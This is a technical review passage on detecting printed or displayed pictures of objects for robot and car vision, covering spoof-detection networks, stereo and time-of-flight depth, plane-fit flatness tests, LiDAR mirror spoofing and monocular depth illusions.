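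Stehouwer and colleagues assume that each camera and each screen leaves its own faint pattern in an image, whatever the image shows. Their generator network, GOGen, learns one such pattern for each device. To imitate an iPad filmed with a webcam, it takes a genuine image $I$, the webcam's pattern $N_c$ and the iPad's pattern $N_m$, and stacks them:

$$T = [I,\ N_c,\ N_m]$$

Further layers adapt the patterns to the picture and output an artificial fake. A second network, GODisc, learns to tell artificial fakes from real fakes, and training adjusts GOGen to make the two harder to distinguish.

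The third network, GOLab, decides whether an object is real. It receives squares of 64 by 64 pixels and identifies which camera took them and which screen, if any, was in front of the camera. If it outputs "no screen", the object counts as real. During training, GOLab's errors help correct GOGen, whose generated fakes can then fill gaps in GOLab's training data.

For the main test, the researchers trained on 13 objects and two backgrounds and tested on the other 11 objects and five backgrounds. They did not hold back any cameras or screens for the test. GOLab's average error was 6.3%. The best of four older methods for faces, by Atoum and others, had an error of 13.4% after training on the same videos. GOPad, a simpler network that learned only "real" or "fake", had an error of 20.6%. Training GOLab to identify the cameras as well as the screens helped, since its error rose to 22.1% when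 it learned to identify only the screens.

GOLab identified the right camera in 88% of the videos but the right medium in only 43%. If its most likely label had been treated as final, it would have accepted 193 of 1,616 screen videos (12%) as real objects. This share varied from 2% for a Samsung tablet to 21% for an Acer laptop. It also depended on features unrelated to fakes, since GOLab tended to label patterned carpets as screens and smooth, shiny surfaces as real.

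The artificial fakes helped only when GOLab already had a reasonable amount of data. With half the genuine videos and a third of the fakes, adding the artificial ones reduced the error from 19.6% to 14.9%. With half as many of each, adding them made no real difference.

To test the programs on unfamiliar devices, the researchers applied them to two collections of faces, OULU-NPU and SiW. The table gives the average errors. The method by Atoum and others appears twice, trained once on GOSet and once on faces from a different collection than the one in the test.

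| Program | Training | GOSet | OULU-NPU | SiW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLab | Objects | 6.3% | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| GOPad | Objects | 20.6% | 33.4% | 9.5% |
| Atoum and others | Objects | 13.4% | 32.9% | 8.2% |
| Atoum and others | Faces | 37.0% | 11.8% | 11.0% |

GOLab did best on familiar devices but worst of the three object-trained programs on unfamiliar ones. It had learned to identify particular cameras and screens, which is of little use when the devices change. The SiW column shows that a program trained on staplers and keys can work on faces, so the unfamiliar subject is not the main obstacle. On OULU-NPU, which also includes paper prints, the object-trained programs performed much closer to chance. Stehouwer and colleagues attribute this to the new cameras and media. *MToFNet* (2021) gives a similar reason for adding measured depth, which is that detectors can rely too heavily on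 moiré.

### From sales photographs to a robot's camera

Stehouwer and colleagues were thinking of online shopping, where a buyer on eBay might want to know whether a seller photographed an item he owns or only a picture of it. In that case the whole photograph is either genuine or fake, so GOLab can classify 20 random squares from each frame and use the majority result.

Almost all of a robot's image shows real things, even if the mug in it is a print. The mug takes up 2.4% of the example camera's image, so on average fewer than one of 20 random squares would be centred on it. The robot would therefore have to check each detected object separately. An 85-pixel mug has room for only one 64-pixel square unless the squares overlap.

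A moving camera also blurs the image. In Jourabloo and colleagues' tests on faces, artificial blur raised the average error from 1.5% to as much as 4.9%. A shopping site can ask the seller for a sharper photograph. A robot with a camera on its wrist could take one itself, but it would have to come within 11 cm of the paper to record the coarse halftone cells. By that point, the arm would have made most of the reach that the check was meant to prevent.

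Even GOLab's error on familiar devices would be inconvenient in daily use. If a robot handled 500 real objects a day and mistook 6.3% of them for pictures, it would reject about 31.

### Prints from an unfamiliar printer

Much of the recent research on re-photographed prints is about identity documents. A forger can edit the image of a card, print it and photograph the result for an online check. Fine detail is easier to capture here than with a robot's camera, because when a card 8.6 cm wide fills an image 4,000 pixels across, each pixel covers about 0.02 mm, which is 44 times finer than the example camera's view of the mug. But the genuine card is also printed, so the program has to distinguish one round of printing from two.

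*Domain Generalization for Document Authentication against Practical Recapturing Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the most encouraging figures for unfamiliar printers. Its dataset has 132 images of genuine documents and 972 of recaptured ones, collected with a variety of printers, papers and cameras. The network compares a questionable document with known examples of the same type. In the hardest test, with new types of document from new devices, it accepted fewer than 5% of recaptured documents as genuine (APCER) and rejected 5.56% of genuine ones (BPCER).

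This is much better than most results for faces from an unfamiliar collection, but the network needed several genuine and several recaptured examples of each new type of document. A robot would need the equivalent for every object it might handle, such as photographs of the real mug and of prints of it. The BPCER may also have been calculated from few genuine documents, since 5.56% is one in eighteen.

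Research since then gives little reason to expect that a detector will work on every printer. *Identity Card Presentation Attack Detection* (2025), a review of work from 2020 to 2025, lists poor transfer to new attacks and other types of document as a basic limitation of the field. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) tested publicly available models on artificially generated identity cards that the models had not seen. At strict settings, even the strongest model accepted more than 25% of the fakes. That test changed how the fakes were made, not just the printer, so it gives little evidence of how much a new printer alone would matter.

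Printing can also hide evidence of editing. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) printed and scanned genuine and blended portraits at 300 and 600 dots per inch, then used the scans to test eight detectors trained only on digital images. They point out that the added dots, colour changes and noise may cover the fine traces of blending that such detectors rely on. The marks that help one program recognise a print may therefore make it harder for another to detect editing.

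Manufacturers have a similar problem with copy detection patterns, fine printed patterns on packaging that lose detail when copied. According to *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns* (2026), existing methods for checking them usually learn from a single printer and are less reliable on others. The paper's method gives the program the original digital pattern and the identity of the authentic printer. A manufacturer has both, but they are not available to a robot looking at a photograph of a mug.

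## Measuring depth

A photograph printed on flat paper is itself flat, so a sensor that measures distance can tell a mug from a print of one, even if the ink and paper leave no usable trace. The sensor only has to be precise enough to detect 4 cm of relief. Several kinds of sensor can do this at arm's length, but they do worse across a room and often return no distance for glass or polished metal.

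### Four ways to get a distance

A stereo camera takes two pictures at once from slightly different positions. The distance between the two lenses is the baseline. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures its disparity, which is the shift in pixels from one picture to the other. With a focal length $f$ and a baseline $b$, a point at distance $Z$ has the disparity

$$D = \frac{f\,b}{Z}$$

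With a second, identical camera 5 cm to the right of the example camera, the mug's outline, 60 cm away, shifts by 640 × 5 / 60, or 53.3 pixels, between the two images. The mug's nearest point, 56 cm away, shifts by 57.1 pixels. On a print that stands 60 cm away and faces the cameras, every point shifts by 53.3 pixels. If the print is tilted, the shift changes steadily across the sheet, without the bulge a real mug would add.

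Stereo software needs visible detail to match. On a plain white mug, one patch of glaze looks much like the next, so the software may pair the wrong points or find no match.

Structured light avoids this by replacing one camera with a projector that casts a known pattern, usually infrared, onto the scene. The remaining camera measures how far each part of the pattern has shifted, and the same formula gives the distance. Apple's Face ID works this way. Sunlight also contains infrared and can drown out the pattern.

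A time-of-flight sensor sends out light and measures how long it takes to return. If the round trip takes $\Delta t$ and $c$ is the speed of light, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

The front of the mug is 4 cm nearer than its outline, so its light returns 0.27 billionths of a second earlier. Many small sensors make the light flicker very fast and measure how far the returning flicker lags behind the outgoing one, instead of timing single pulses. At 100 million flickers a second, the 4 cm difference changes the lag by about 10 degrees of a 360-degree cycle.

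LiDAR, the laser sensor on many self-driving cars, usually applies the same timing principle to narrow beams sent in many directions. Each returning beam adds one point to a point cloud. LiDAR reaches much further than a phone's sensor, but its points are sparse. If 128 rows of beams cover 45 degrees vertically, neighbouring rows are 3 cm apart at a distance of 5 metres, and only two or three of them would hit a mug.

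### How the stereo error grows with distance

Solving the disparity formula for distance gives $Z = fb/D$. A small disparity error $\delta D$ then causes a depth error of about

$$\delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2\,\delta D}{f\,b}$$

The error grows with the square of the distance. The table assumes a disparity error of 0.1 pixel and the 5 cm baseline.

| Distance to outline | Width of mug | Extra disparity of mug's front | Depth error |
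|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 85 pixels | 3.8 pixels | 1.1 mm |
| 1 m | 51 pixels | 1.3 pixels | 3.1 mm |
| 2 m | 26 pixels | 0.33 pixels | 13 mm |
| 5 m | 10 pixels | 0.05 pixels | 78 mm |

The mug's 40 mm of relief is about 36 times the depth error at 60 cm, but at 5 metres the error is almost twice the relief.

Real cameras follow this pattern fairly closely. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured the noise of an Intel RealSense D405, a short-range stereo camera mounted on a robot's wrist. At a distance of 12.5 cm the noise was 0.17 mm, and at 62.5 cm it was 2.71 mm, so it grew roughly as the distance to the power 1.79. Their fitted curve gives 2.5 mm at 60 cm. The formula gives 3.1 mm for the example camera with the D405's 18 mm baseline, so an error of 0.1 pixel is at least plausible.

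A wider baseline reduces the error, but the two cameras then share less of the scene and their views of an object differ more, which makes matching harder. In *StereoPolicy*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied both baseline and distance in a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool. The robot succeeded most often when the baseline was 9 to 13% of the distance to the object, which would be about 5 to 8 cm at a distance of 60 cm. This range is only a rough guide for a flatness test, because they measured the robot's success rate rather than depth accuracy, and the robot used the pair of images directly.

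### Fitting a plane

A robot with a depth sensor can check a detected object for flatness before it reaches:

1. Take the depth measurements inside the detected object's outline and drop the missing ones. A rectangular box is not good enough. If a cut-out print stands 20 cm in front of a wall and a tenth of the pixels in the box show the wall, those pixels alone can add up to 6 cm of apparent relief.
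2. Turn each remaining pixel into a position in space. A pixel at $(x, y)$ with depth $Z$ lies at $X = xZ/f$ and $Y = yZ/f$.
3. Find the plane $Z = pX + qY + s$ that fits these positions best.
4. Calculate each position's distance $r_i$ from the plane, which is its residual, and combine the $N$ residuals into one typical value, the root mean square:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2}$$

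5. Compare $R$ with the sensor's noise at that distance and with the value that a real object of that kind would give.

The robot needs to fit a plane because the difference between the largest and smallest depths also depends on the print's tilt. A print 8 cm wide at 45 degrees to the camera has one edge 5.7 cm further away than the other, which is more than the mug's relief. The fitted plane tilts with the paper and removes that difference.

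The mug's $R$ is much smaller than 4 cm, because most of its visible surface lies between the very front and the outline. For a cylinder 8 cm across, $R$ is about 8.9 mm. For a print, $R$ would be only the noise, which is 1.1 mm in the worked example, so the test easily separates a mug from a print at 60 cm.

Real sensors often lose the edges of a round object, where the surface turns away from the camera. If a tenth of the mug's width is missing on each side, $R$ falls to 4.6 mm. That is still well above the 2.5 mm that a print would leave with the D405 at this distance, but the margin is much smaller than the full 4 cm would suggest. Rasool and colleagues measured sensor noise with almost exactly this procedure, fitting a plane to a 6 by 6 cm patch of table in each frame. A flat print with enough detail should leave similar residuals, although they were not trying to detect pictures.

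The last step needs an expected relief for each kind of object, because a mug and a dinner plate differ greatly in relief and a real playing card has none. The test also detects relief in a bent print.

### What averaging can recover

At 60 cm the mug covers about 7,200 pixels. Estimating the three numbers that define a plane takes far fewer, so losing a fifth of the pixels at random would hardly matter.

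Averaging can also reveal relief smaller than the error of a single pixel. At 5 metres the mug covers about 100 pixels, each with an error of 78 mm. The middle half of its width is on average 14 mm nearer than the outer half. Averaging 50 pixels reduces the error to 11 mm, but the difference between two such averages has an error of 16 mm, so one pair of pictures is not enough. A hundred pairs would reduce that error to 1.6 mm, which is small enough to show the mug's relief clearly.

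This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they usually aren't. Stereo software matches small patches, so neighbouring pixels share much of their error. If it uses patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the 100 pixels contain closer to four separate measurements. And if neither the camera nor the scene moves, many of the same matching errors recur in every picture. Averaging the pictures reduces random errors, such as those from image sensor noise, but not the recurring ones.

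Some of the errors that remain after averaging are harmless. If a slight misalignment of the cameras puts the whole mug 5 cm too far away, the fitted plane moves back too and the residuals barely change. An error that bends a flat surface is a problem, because the bend looks just like relief. Averaging also can't fill in parts of the object that the sensor never measured.

### Printed faces in stereo

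The best direct evidence for stereo on actual prints comes from face authentication. In *Do We Need Depth in State-Of-The-Art Face Authentication?* (2020), Livne, Aviv and colleagues used two grey-scale cameras 3 cm apart, with faces less than a metre away. Their neural network learns directly from the differences between the two images, without calculating a depth map.

Cropping the face from each image normally destroys some of the depth information. If the face is 50 pixels further left in one image and the software centres it in both crops, that 50-pixel offset is lost. For face recognition, Livne and colleagues therefore gave the network four more inputs, which record the original column and row of each pixel in the two crops. They prepared the images in their spoofing test the same way.

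Researchers trained a network to detect fake faces without filming any fakes. To simulate each print, they took a picture of a real face, placed every pixel on an imaginary plane tilted by up to 20 degrees, and calculated how two cameras would record it. They then tested the network on real A4 prints and on television and laptop screens, all showing people who had not appeared in training.

| Shown to the cameras | Stereo images | Classified correctly | Errors (approx.) |
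|---|---|---|---|
| Printed faces | 510 | 99.8% | 1 |
| Faces on screens | 446 | 96.2% | 17 |
| Real people | 3,580 | 97.2% | 100 |

The network classified 0.2% of prints and 3.8% of screens as real (the APCER, in face recognition terms) and 2.8% of real objects as fake (the BPCER). The artificial prints had no paper texture, page edges or reflections, so Livne and colleagues conclude that the network relied on geometry.

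That conclusion seems sound. The network could instead have learned a flaw in the simulation, for example that both views of an artificial print come from one photograph and have the same grain. But a network that relied on matching grain should have failed on the 510 prints, because two real cameras filming real paper do not record the same grain.

The higher error for screens is harder to explain. Reflections may contribute, because a lamp reflected in a glossy screen appears to lie behind the glass and shifts differently from the picture. The number of separate prints and screens would also be useful to know, because 510 images of a few sheets are weaker evidence than images of 510 different sheets.

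A network for household objects, unlike this one, would have to learn that a mug bulges by several centimetres and a book hardly at all.

### Objects on screens and a phone's depth sensor

*MToFNet* tested measured depth on everyday objects. Like GOSet, the collection of objects filmed from screens, it was meant for online marketplaces. The researchers used the time-of-flight sensor of a Samsung Galaxy Note 10 and collected 12,529 colour images, each paired with a depth map, covering 27 kinds of object, including cups, bottles and books. For the fakes, they photographed pictures shown on 14 screens and by two projectors, but no paper prints.

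The colour images had 1280 by 720 pixels and the depth maps had 240 by 180. The researchers also reduced each depth value from 16 bits to 8, which leaves 256 levels. If those levels covered 2.56 metres, each would stand for 1 cm, and the mug's relief would span four levels.

The method tries to stop the program from learning the moiré stripes of particular screens. It trains two networks that compress their input to a short code and rebuild the depth map from it. One of them receives the colour image and the depth map, but only of real objects. The other receives only depth maps, from real objects and displays alike. For a real object, training also pushes the two codes towards each other:

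$$L_{\text{rep}} = \left\lVert E_M(x_I, x_T) - E_T(x_T) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $x_I$ is the image, $x_T$ is the depth map, and $E_M$ and $E_T$ are the parts of the two networks that produce the codes. The codes need not match for a picture on a screen, so a small classifier can recognise a fake by the mismatch. The classifier still needs labelled examples of fakes.

After training with one display, the program correctly classified 96.7% of the images on the other displays with depth maps and 44.8% without them, slightly worse than chance. Training on more displays helped less than adding depth. An ordinary network trained on colour images improved from 46% to 75% on unfamiliar displays when the number of training displays rose from one to fifteen.

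Most of the gain seems to come from the depth data rather than the paired networks. An older method that only examines the mixture of coarse and fine patterns in the depth map reached 93.3%. Those patterns may not reflect flatness alone. The researchers found more artefacts in the depth maps of displays than in the colour images, so a program could partly learn how a glass panel disturbs infrared light. They also photographed all the displays in the dark. If the real objects were in a lit room, stray infrared could have added another difference unrelated to shape.

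The averages also suggest that the failures were not spread evenly across the displays. The program scored 96.67% on the 15 unfamiliar displays and 96.88% on all 16. A score of 50%, no better than guessing, on one unfamiliar display and 100% on all the others would produce exactly these averages.

Projectors were the hardest medium for the program when it had trained on other kinds of display. Printed paper may be hard too, because a projection screen is a matte sheet and probably reflects infrared light much more like paper than like a glass panel. A detector that had learned the artefacts of glass would miss both projections and prints. A plane fit would avoid this weakness because it checks only the shape.

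### Using focus instead of a depth sensor

An ordinary camera can also get some information about distance from blur. A lens brings one distance into sharp focus, and points nearer or further away spread into small discs. A narrower lens opening keeps more of the scene sharp. *Seeing Through the Blur* (Jeon and Woo, 2025) gives an example in which only the subject is sharp at f/2.8, while the foreground and background are sharp too at f/11.

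*MToFNet* cites an earlier method, DoFNet (2020), that detects pictures by comparing the depth of field in two images taken from the same viewpoint with different focal lengths. DoFNet's dataset has 2,757 images of six subjects and three kinds of fake medium.

Changing the focus can also help distinguish a real scene from a print. When the camera refocuses from a real mug to the wall behind it, the mug blurs and the wall sharpens. In a print of the same scene, the mug and wall lie on one sheet, so they sharpen and blur together. If the wall was blurred in the original photograph, refocusing on the print cannot make it sharp. *Learning Depth from Focus in the Wild* (2022) describes a more general method, which takes a series of pictures at different focus distances and estimates each point's distance from the picture in which it is sharpest.

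If somebody has cut out the printed mug, the wall behind it is real and the camera has to detect relief within the mug itself. For a lens with an opening of width $A$ focused at distance $Z_0$, a point at distance $Z$ blurs into a disc with a diameter of about

$$B = f A \left|\frac{1}{Z} - \frac{1}{Z_0}\right|$$

This is the stereo formula with the lens opening in place of the baseline. With the 5 cm baseline, the mug's front and outline differed by 3.8 pixels. With a lens opening of 2 mm, which is typical of a phone, the blur in the example camera's image is 0.15 pixels, which the software would hardly detect. An opening of 25 mm would give 1.9 pixels.

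Some cameras split each pixel in two, with one half receiving light from the left side of the lens and the other from the right. *Learning Depth from Focus in the Wild* explains that this gives two slightly shifted images with a very narrow baseline. They can show relief up close, but less reliably at 60 cm. Focus is therefore more useful for a whole photographed scene, or for a camera that can come within a few centimetres of the object.

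### Glass, steel and black plastic

Depth sensors need light to return from the object's own surface. Clear glass lets most of it through, so a time-of-flight sensor may measure the distance to the table behind a glass, or a mixture of the distances to the glass and the table. Polished steel reflects the light away from the sensor, and stereo software may match the reflection of the room instead of the metal. Dark materials can absorb so much infrared that too little comes back to measure.

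Han and colleagues had a robot arm hang plastic, steel and glass mugs on a holder. In one of their depth recordings, the glass mug is missing entirely. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials for each of three policies.

| Input | Plastic | Steel | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Colour image and depth map | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Two colour images, compared by the network | 15 | 13 | 3 |

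The depth map did not help with any of the three mugs. But the glass mug was almost as hard for the policy that used only colour images, so missing depth cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing the two colour images gave the best results, but only three successes out of 20. None of these trials used pictures of mugs.

Such materials mainly cause false alarms in a flatness test. If the sensor measures the table through a real drinking glass, the points fit a plane and the glass looks like a picture. A program should therefore report "unknown" when much of the object has no depth readings, and treat a flat result as doubtful when the plane continues smoothly into the table or wall behind the object. A photo lying on the table would also trigger the second check, so that check can't tell the photo from the glass.

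### Why a robot may ignore its depth sensor

Even if a robot has a depth sensor, the network controlling its arm may not use it. PointVLA evidently used depth data when it adjusted to a higher piece of bread, but Rasool and colleagues found that policies can learn to ignore depth data when parts of it are missing.

Their D405 had no valid depth for 3.4% to 22.1% of pixels, depending on the distance. The researchers reproduced the camera's noise and holes separately in a simulator, where a robot arm picked up or stacked cubes. They trained each policy eight times and tested each copy in 200 trials. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the same kind of policy without depth. For picking up a cube, it gives the range over three image encoders.

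| Depth input | Picking up a cube | Stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | +8.2 to +8.8 | +17.1 |
| With the camera's noise | +9.9 to +10.0 | +19.3 |
| With the camera's noise and holes | −1.3 to +1.8 | +6.4 |

Noise did no measurable harm, and the policies kept most of the benefit of depth even at 20 times the measured noise level. Holes covering about a sixth of the wrist camera's image removed that benefit. To test whether the policies used depth at all, the researchers gave them the depth map of a different scene. Policies trained without holes lost 8 to 33 percentage points, but the policies trained with holes lost at most 2.4 because they had been working almost entirely from the colour images. Such a policy would probably reach for a photograph as readily as one without a depth sensor, though the researchers did not test this.

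The policies received a second map that marked which depth values were missing, and these marks were a large part of the problem. When the researchers replaced each missing value with the nearest valid one and marked it as valid, the benefit for picking up a cube returned to between 7 and 11 points. Replacing the missing values without changing the marks did not help.

Training on perfect depth and then using a real sensor could be even worse. When holes appeared in the depth data only after training, at the camera's normal rate, policies with two of the encoders did 14 and 27 points worse than policies that never used depth.

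These results come from simulated cubes and small policies, not from VLAs. The simulation placed the holes at random, whereas real ones cluster on particular surfaces. It also gave each pixel an independent error, and noise that bends whole surfaces might do more damage.

Filling holes in the depth map also conflicts with the flatness test. Filling the hole left by a glass with nearby values from the table creates a flat surface that the test would count as evidence of a picture. A robot could give the filled map to its policy and keep the original, with the holes still marked, for the flatness test.

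### Mirrors and false objects in LiDAR

A depth sensor can also report an object that isn't there. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, deceived a car's LiDAR with ordinary mirrors that cost about $60 in total. The LiDAR assumes that light travels out and back along a straight line. If a beam hits a mirror and bounces to another object, it returns by the same bent path, and the sensor calculates

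$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

where $d_{LM}$ is the distance from the LiDAR to the mirror and $d_{MS}$ the distance from the mirror to the object. A wall 3 metres from a mirror that is itself 5 metres from the car therefore appears 8 metres away, behind the mirror.

Yahia and colleagues placed up to six mirror tiles, each 30 cm square, at the edge of an intersection. Their car, a Kia Soul, ran the open-source driving software Autoware. With two tiles, the software reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with about 65% confidence, and with six, 74%. When the car drove itself at 8 km/h, it stopped for the false object in every successful attack. The angle of the mirrors determined whether the object appeared well before the turn or suddenly at close range. The researchers do not give the attack's success rate, and they did not test higher speeds on the road.

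In another experiment, the researchers placed a 60 by 40 cm mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from the parked car. The cone vanished from the point cloud at all four mirror angles, and the software marked the space as free. The mirror did not show up as an obstacle either.

The flatness test would not catch the false car, because the car's points come from a real object and have that object's relief, only in the wrong place. The same problem occurs indoors when a robot looks at a mug in a mirror. A stereo camera and a time-of-flight sensor both measure a mug with 4 cm of relief behind the glass, and the colour image shows one there too. A reflection can therefore pass a flatness test that a print would fail, but it requires a real mug.

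Yahia and colleagues suggest comparing the LiDAR with other sensors. A car that brakes only when its LiDAR and camera agree would ignore the false car, as it would a projected pedestrian, unless the camera also mistook the reflection for a real car. The hidden cone is harder to detect than they suggest, because the mirror stood between the car and the cone and would probably have blocked a windscreen camera's view too.

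They also pointed a thermal camera at both set-ups. The mirror in front of the cone showed up as a cool rectangle against the warm road, and the place where the LiDAR had reported a car was no warmer than its surroundings. This helps rule out a real car with its engine running, which should be warmer. It is less useful for ruling out a real barrier, since one that has stood outside all day may also be as warm as the road.

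## Depth estimated by trained networks

Many robots and cars have no depth sensor and use a trained network to estimate distances from an ordinary camera image. Because the network has only that image, it usually estimates the same shape for a good print of a mug as for a real mug. Networks that match images from two cameras do much better on prints, but some newer networks that use several views still get the shape of a picture wrong.

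### How a network gets depth from one image

Monocular depth estimation predicts a distance for every pixel of a single image. To train the network, researchers collect images with measured depths, for example from LiDAR, or render artificial scenes in which they know every distance. Training then reduces the average difference between the predicted depths $y_i$ and the correct depths $y_i^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|y_i - y_i^*\right|$$

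Some networks predict metric depth, in metres. Others predict relative depth, which leaves the overall scale open, and often an offset too.

Different scenes can produce the same image, so the network has to rely on cues learned from its training data. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists shading, perspective, occlusion and defocus. In an image of a mug, the glaze darkens towards the sides, the round rim appears as an ellipse, the body hides part of the handle, and the background may be blurred. A printed photograph of the mug reproduces all of these cues. People use similar cues and can also be misled by them, as *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes.

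A network can also misjudge a print's distance by relying on familiar size. A half-size print of a mug 30 cm away looks as large as the real mug at 60 cm. A network that has learned how big mugs usually are will tend to estimate 60 cm, and a robot that relies on this estimate would run its hand into the paper halfway there.

More training cannot help a network tell a print from a real object when their images are identical. Suppose one in 1,000 mug images in the training data shows a perfect print, correctly labelled as flat. The network has to give the same answer for all 1,000. The formula above is minimised by the median, which is 4 cm of relief, while squared error is minimised by the mean, which is 3.996 cm. Most real prints are not perfect, and a network might learn to recognise the edge of the paper or the wall around a mural, so its performance on them has to be tested.

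### Five kinds of illusion

*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of almost 3,000 scenes and roughly 200,000 images. The images show scenes painted on walls and floors, pictures on paper, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors or other reflective objects. The 178,912 training frames came from web videos and, for mirrors, from video generators.

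No sensor had measured the depths in these videos. The researchers first tried Depth Anything V2, a widely used monocular network, but its estimates on the illusions were completely wrong. They therefore marked each illusion by hand, along with a neighbouring area on the same flat surface. A program fitted a plane to the neighbouring area and extended it across the picture. This works even if nobody knows the camera's focal length, because a flat surface also satisfies a plane equation in pixel position $(u, v)$ and disparity $d$:

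$$\alpha u + \beta v + \delta d + \gamma = 0$$

A plane remains flat if the scale or offset of $d$ changes. A robot could therefore also test relative disparity for flatness, if the network's estimate for the paper were flat.

For testing, the researchers recorded 617 frames of 72 real scenes with a stereo camera and measured the correct depth with a LiDAR camera. These scenes contain only paintings, paper pictures and screens. The table gives the average disparity error and the share of pixels with an error above two pixels. "Rescaled" means the researchers fitted the scale and offset to the measured depth.

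| Network | Input | Average error | Off by more than 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | One image | 21.2 pixels | 66% |
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.8 pixels | 61% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled | One image | 4.4 pixels | 45% |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 6.7 pixels | 53% |
| VGGT | Several views | 6.2 pixels | 53% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 1.6 pixels | 24% |
| Selective-RAFT | Stereo pair | 1.6 pixels | 23% |
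| Fusion of stereo and monocular depth | Stereo pair | 1.8 pixels | 27% |

The paper's summary lists stereo among the methods that illusions fool, but stereo did well on these scenes. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) attributes this to the picture's texture, which is consistent across the two views. It also marks the fusion method as the only one compared that was trained on the illusions, although the original paper can be read as saying the others were too.

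These figures combine errors in distance with errors in shape. Depth Pro's error fell from 12.3 pixels to 4.4 after rescaling, so most of it came from wrong distance. A flatness test needs only the shape, and neither column gives the shape error separately.

### Why several views are not always enough

A stereo network such as RAFT-Stereo relies heavily on where patches of the two images match best to estimate disparity. The ink on a print provides plenty of detail to match.

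DUSt3R and VGGT also compare views, but what they have learned about how objects usually look can outweigh the comparison. Yao and colleagues call this a strong "monocular bias". It probably comes from training, since in most scenes an object's appearance and the comparison of views lead to the same shape. A network can then do well while relying mostly on appearance. The robot policies that reached for the printed ball of paper despite having three cameras also relied mostly on appearance. GP3 was built on VGGT but did not reach for the printed ball, so further training and well-placed cameras can apparently overcome the bias.

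Stereo networks have more trouble with glass and mirrors than with other surfaces. On Booster, a dataset with many shiny and transparent objects, RAFT-Stereo's average error was 9.6 pixels in transparent areas and 3.1 elsewhere. It would probably estimate depth more accurately for a printed picture of a drinking glass than for a real glass.

### A language model as referee

Yao and colleagues wanted to use stereo where matching works and monocular depth elsewhere. Their system calculates both, then gives the camera image and the two depth maps to a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, with a prompt to locate any transparent or reflective objects. An image generator turns the model's internal numbers into a map, and a small network combines this map with the stereo match scores to estimate how reliable stereo is at each pixel.

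The monocular estimate $D_m$ still lacks a scale and an offset. The system looks for the values $s$ and $t$ that bring it closest to the stereo estimate $D_s$:

$$\min_{s,\,t} \sum_{(u,v)} \left(s\,D_m(u,v) + t - D_s(u,v)\right)^2$$

Where stereo seems unreliable, it takes $s$ and $t$ from more reliable areas nearby. A last network merges the two estimates.

On the real pictures, this method was slightly less accurate than plain stereo, with an error of 1.77 pixels against 1.62 for RAFT-Stereo. It did better on Booster, where its average error over whole images was 2.4 pixels, against 4.1 for RAFT-Stereo. In transparent areas, the language model reduced the error from 8.4 pixels for a simple fusion to 7.3. Depth Anything V2 alone had an error of 7.2 pixels there, but it got far more pixels at least slightly wrong.

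The language model is never asked about pictures. Yao and colleagues explain that the patterns that mislead monocular networks are too varied to describe in a prompt. The system therefore estimates a print as flat only if it keeps using the stereo estimate. Given a printed photograph of a drinking glass, the language model may well report glass, and the system may then switch to the monocular estimate, which would give the paper the shape of a glass. Stereo matches the ink well, which might prevent this, but the researchers did not test it.

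### MonoTrap

*Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024) combines stereo and monocular depth estimates without a language model. The team built the MonoTrap dataset to check whether errors in the monocular estimate would spoil the combined estimate. It has 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in walls or floors, or like transparent surfaces with something behind them. A LiDAR camera measured the correct depth.

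| Network | Average relative error | Pixels within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 53.5% | 15% |
| Depth Anything V2, robust scaling | 27.9% | 19% |
| Depth Pro | 47.8% | 22% |
| Depth Pro, robust scaling | 20.8% | 23% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 5.0% | 77% |
| Stereo Anywhere | 3.5% | 80% |

The researchers had to fit the scale and offset of the monocular estimates to the measured depth. An ordinary fit includes the pixels on the illusion, so a false hole can distort the scale of the whole scene. Robust scaling, which ignores pixels that fit badly, roughly halved the errors. Bartolomei and colleagues note that comparing monocular with stereo networks was not the experiment's main goal, but the gap between them remains large even after robust scaling.

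Stereo Anywhere extends RAFT-Stereo with depth estimates from Depth Anything V2, but its score shows that it did not repeat the mistakes in those estimates. Twenty-six scenes are too few to be sure it improves on RAFT-Stereo. At a distance of 60 cm, an error of 3.5% would be 2.1 cm, or half the mug's relief. An error that shifts the whole surface would not affect a flatness test, however.

### How Stereo Anywhere weighs the two estimates

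The system calculates a match score for every pair of positions in the same row of the two images:

$$V_{ijk} = \sum_h F^{L}_{hij}\, F^{R}_{hik}$$

Here $i$ is the row, $j$ and $k$ are the columns in the left and right images, and $F^L$ and $F^R$ contain the numbers that describe each small patch. The system also runs Depth Anything V2 on each image separately and calculates a second set of scores by comparing the directions the estimated surfaces face. On a print, the false mug bulges in both depth maps, so matching the two bulges could still give the true disparity of the paper.

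The second set of scores also helps to fit the scale and offset of the monocular estimate. Each pixel counts according to how clear its match is:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 n}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the match probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and $n$ is the number of possible positions. For an image 640 pixels wide, which the system shrinks to a quarter of that width, $n$ is 160. A single clear match gives $C = 1$, while four equally good matches give 0.73.

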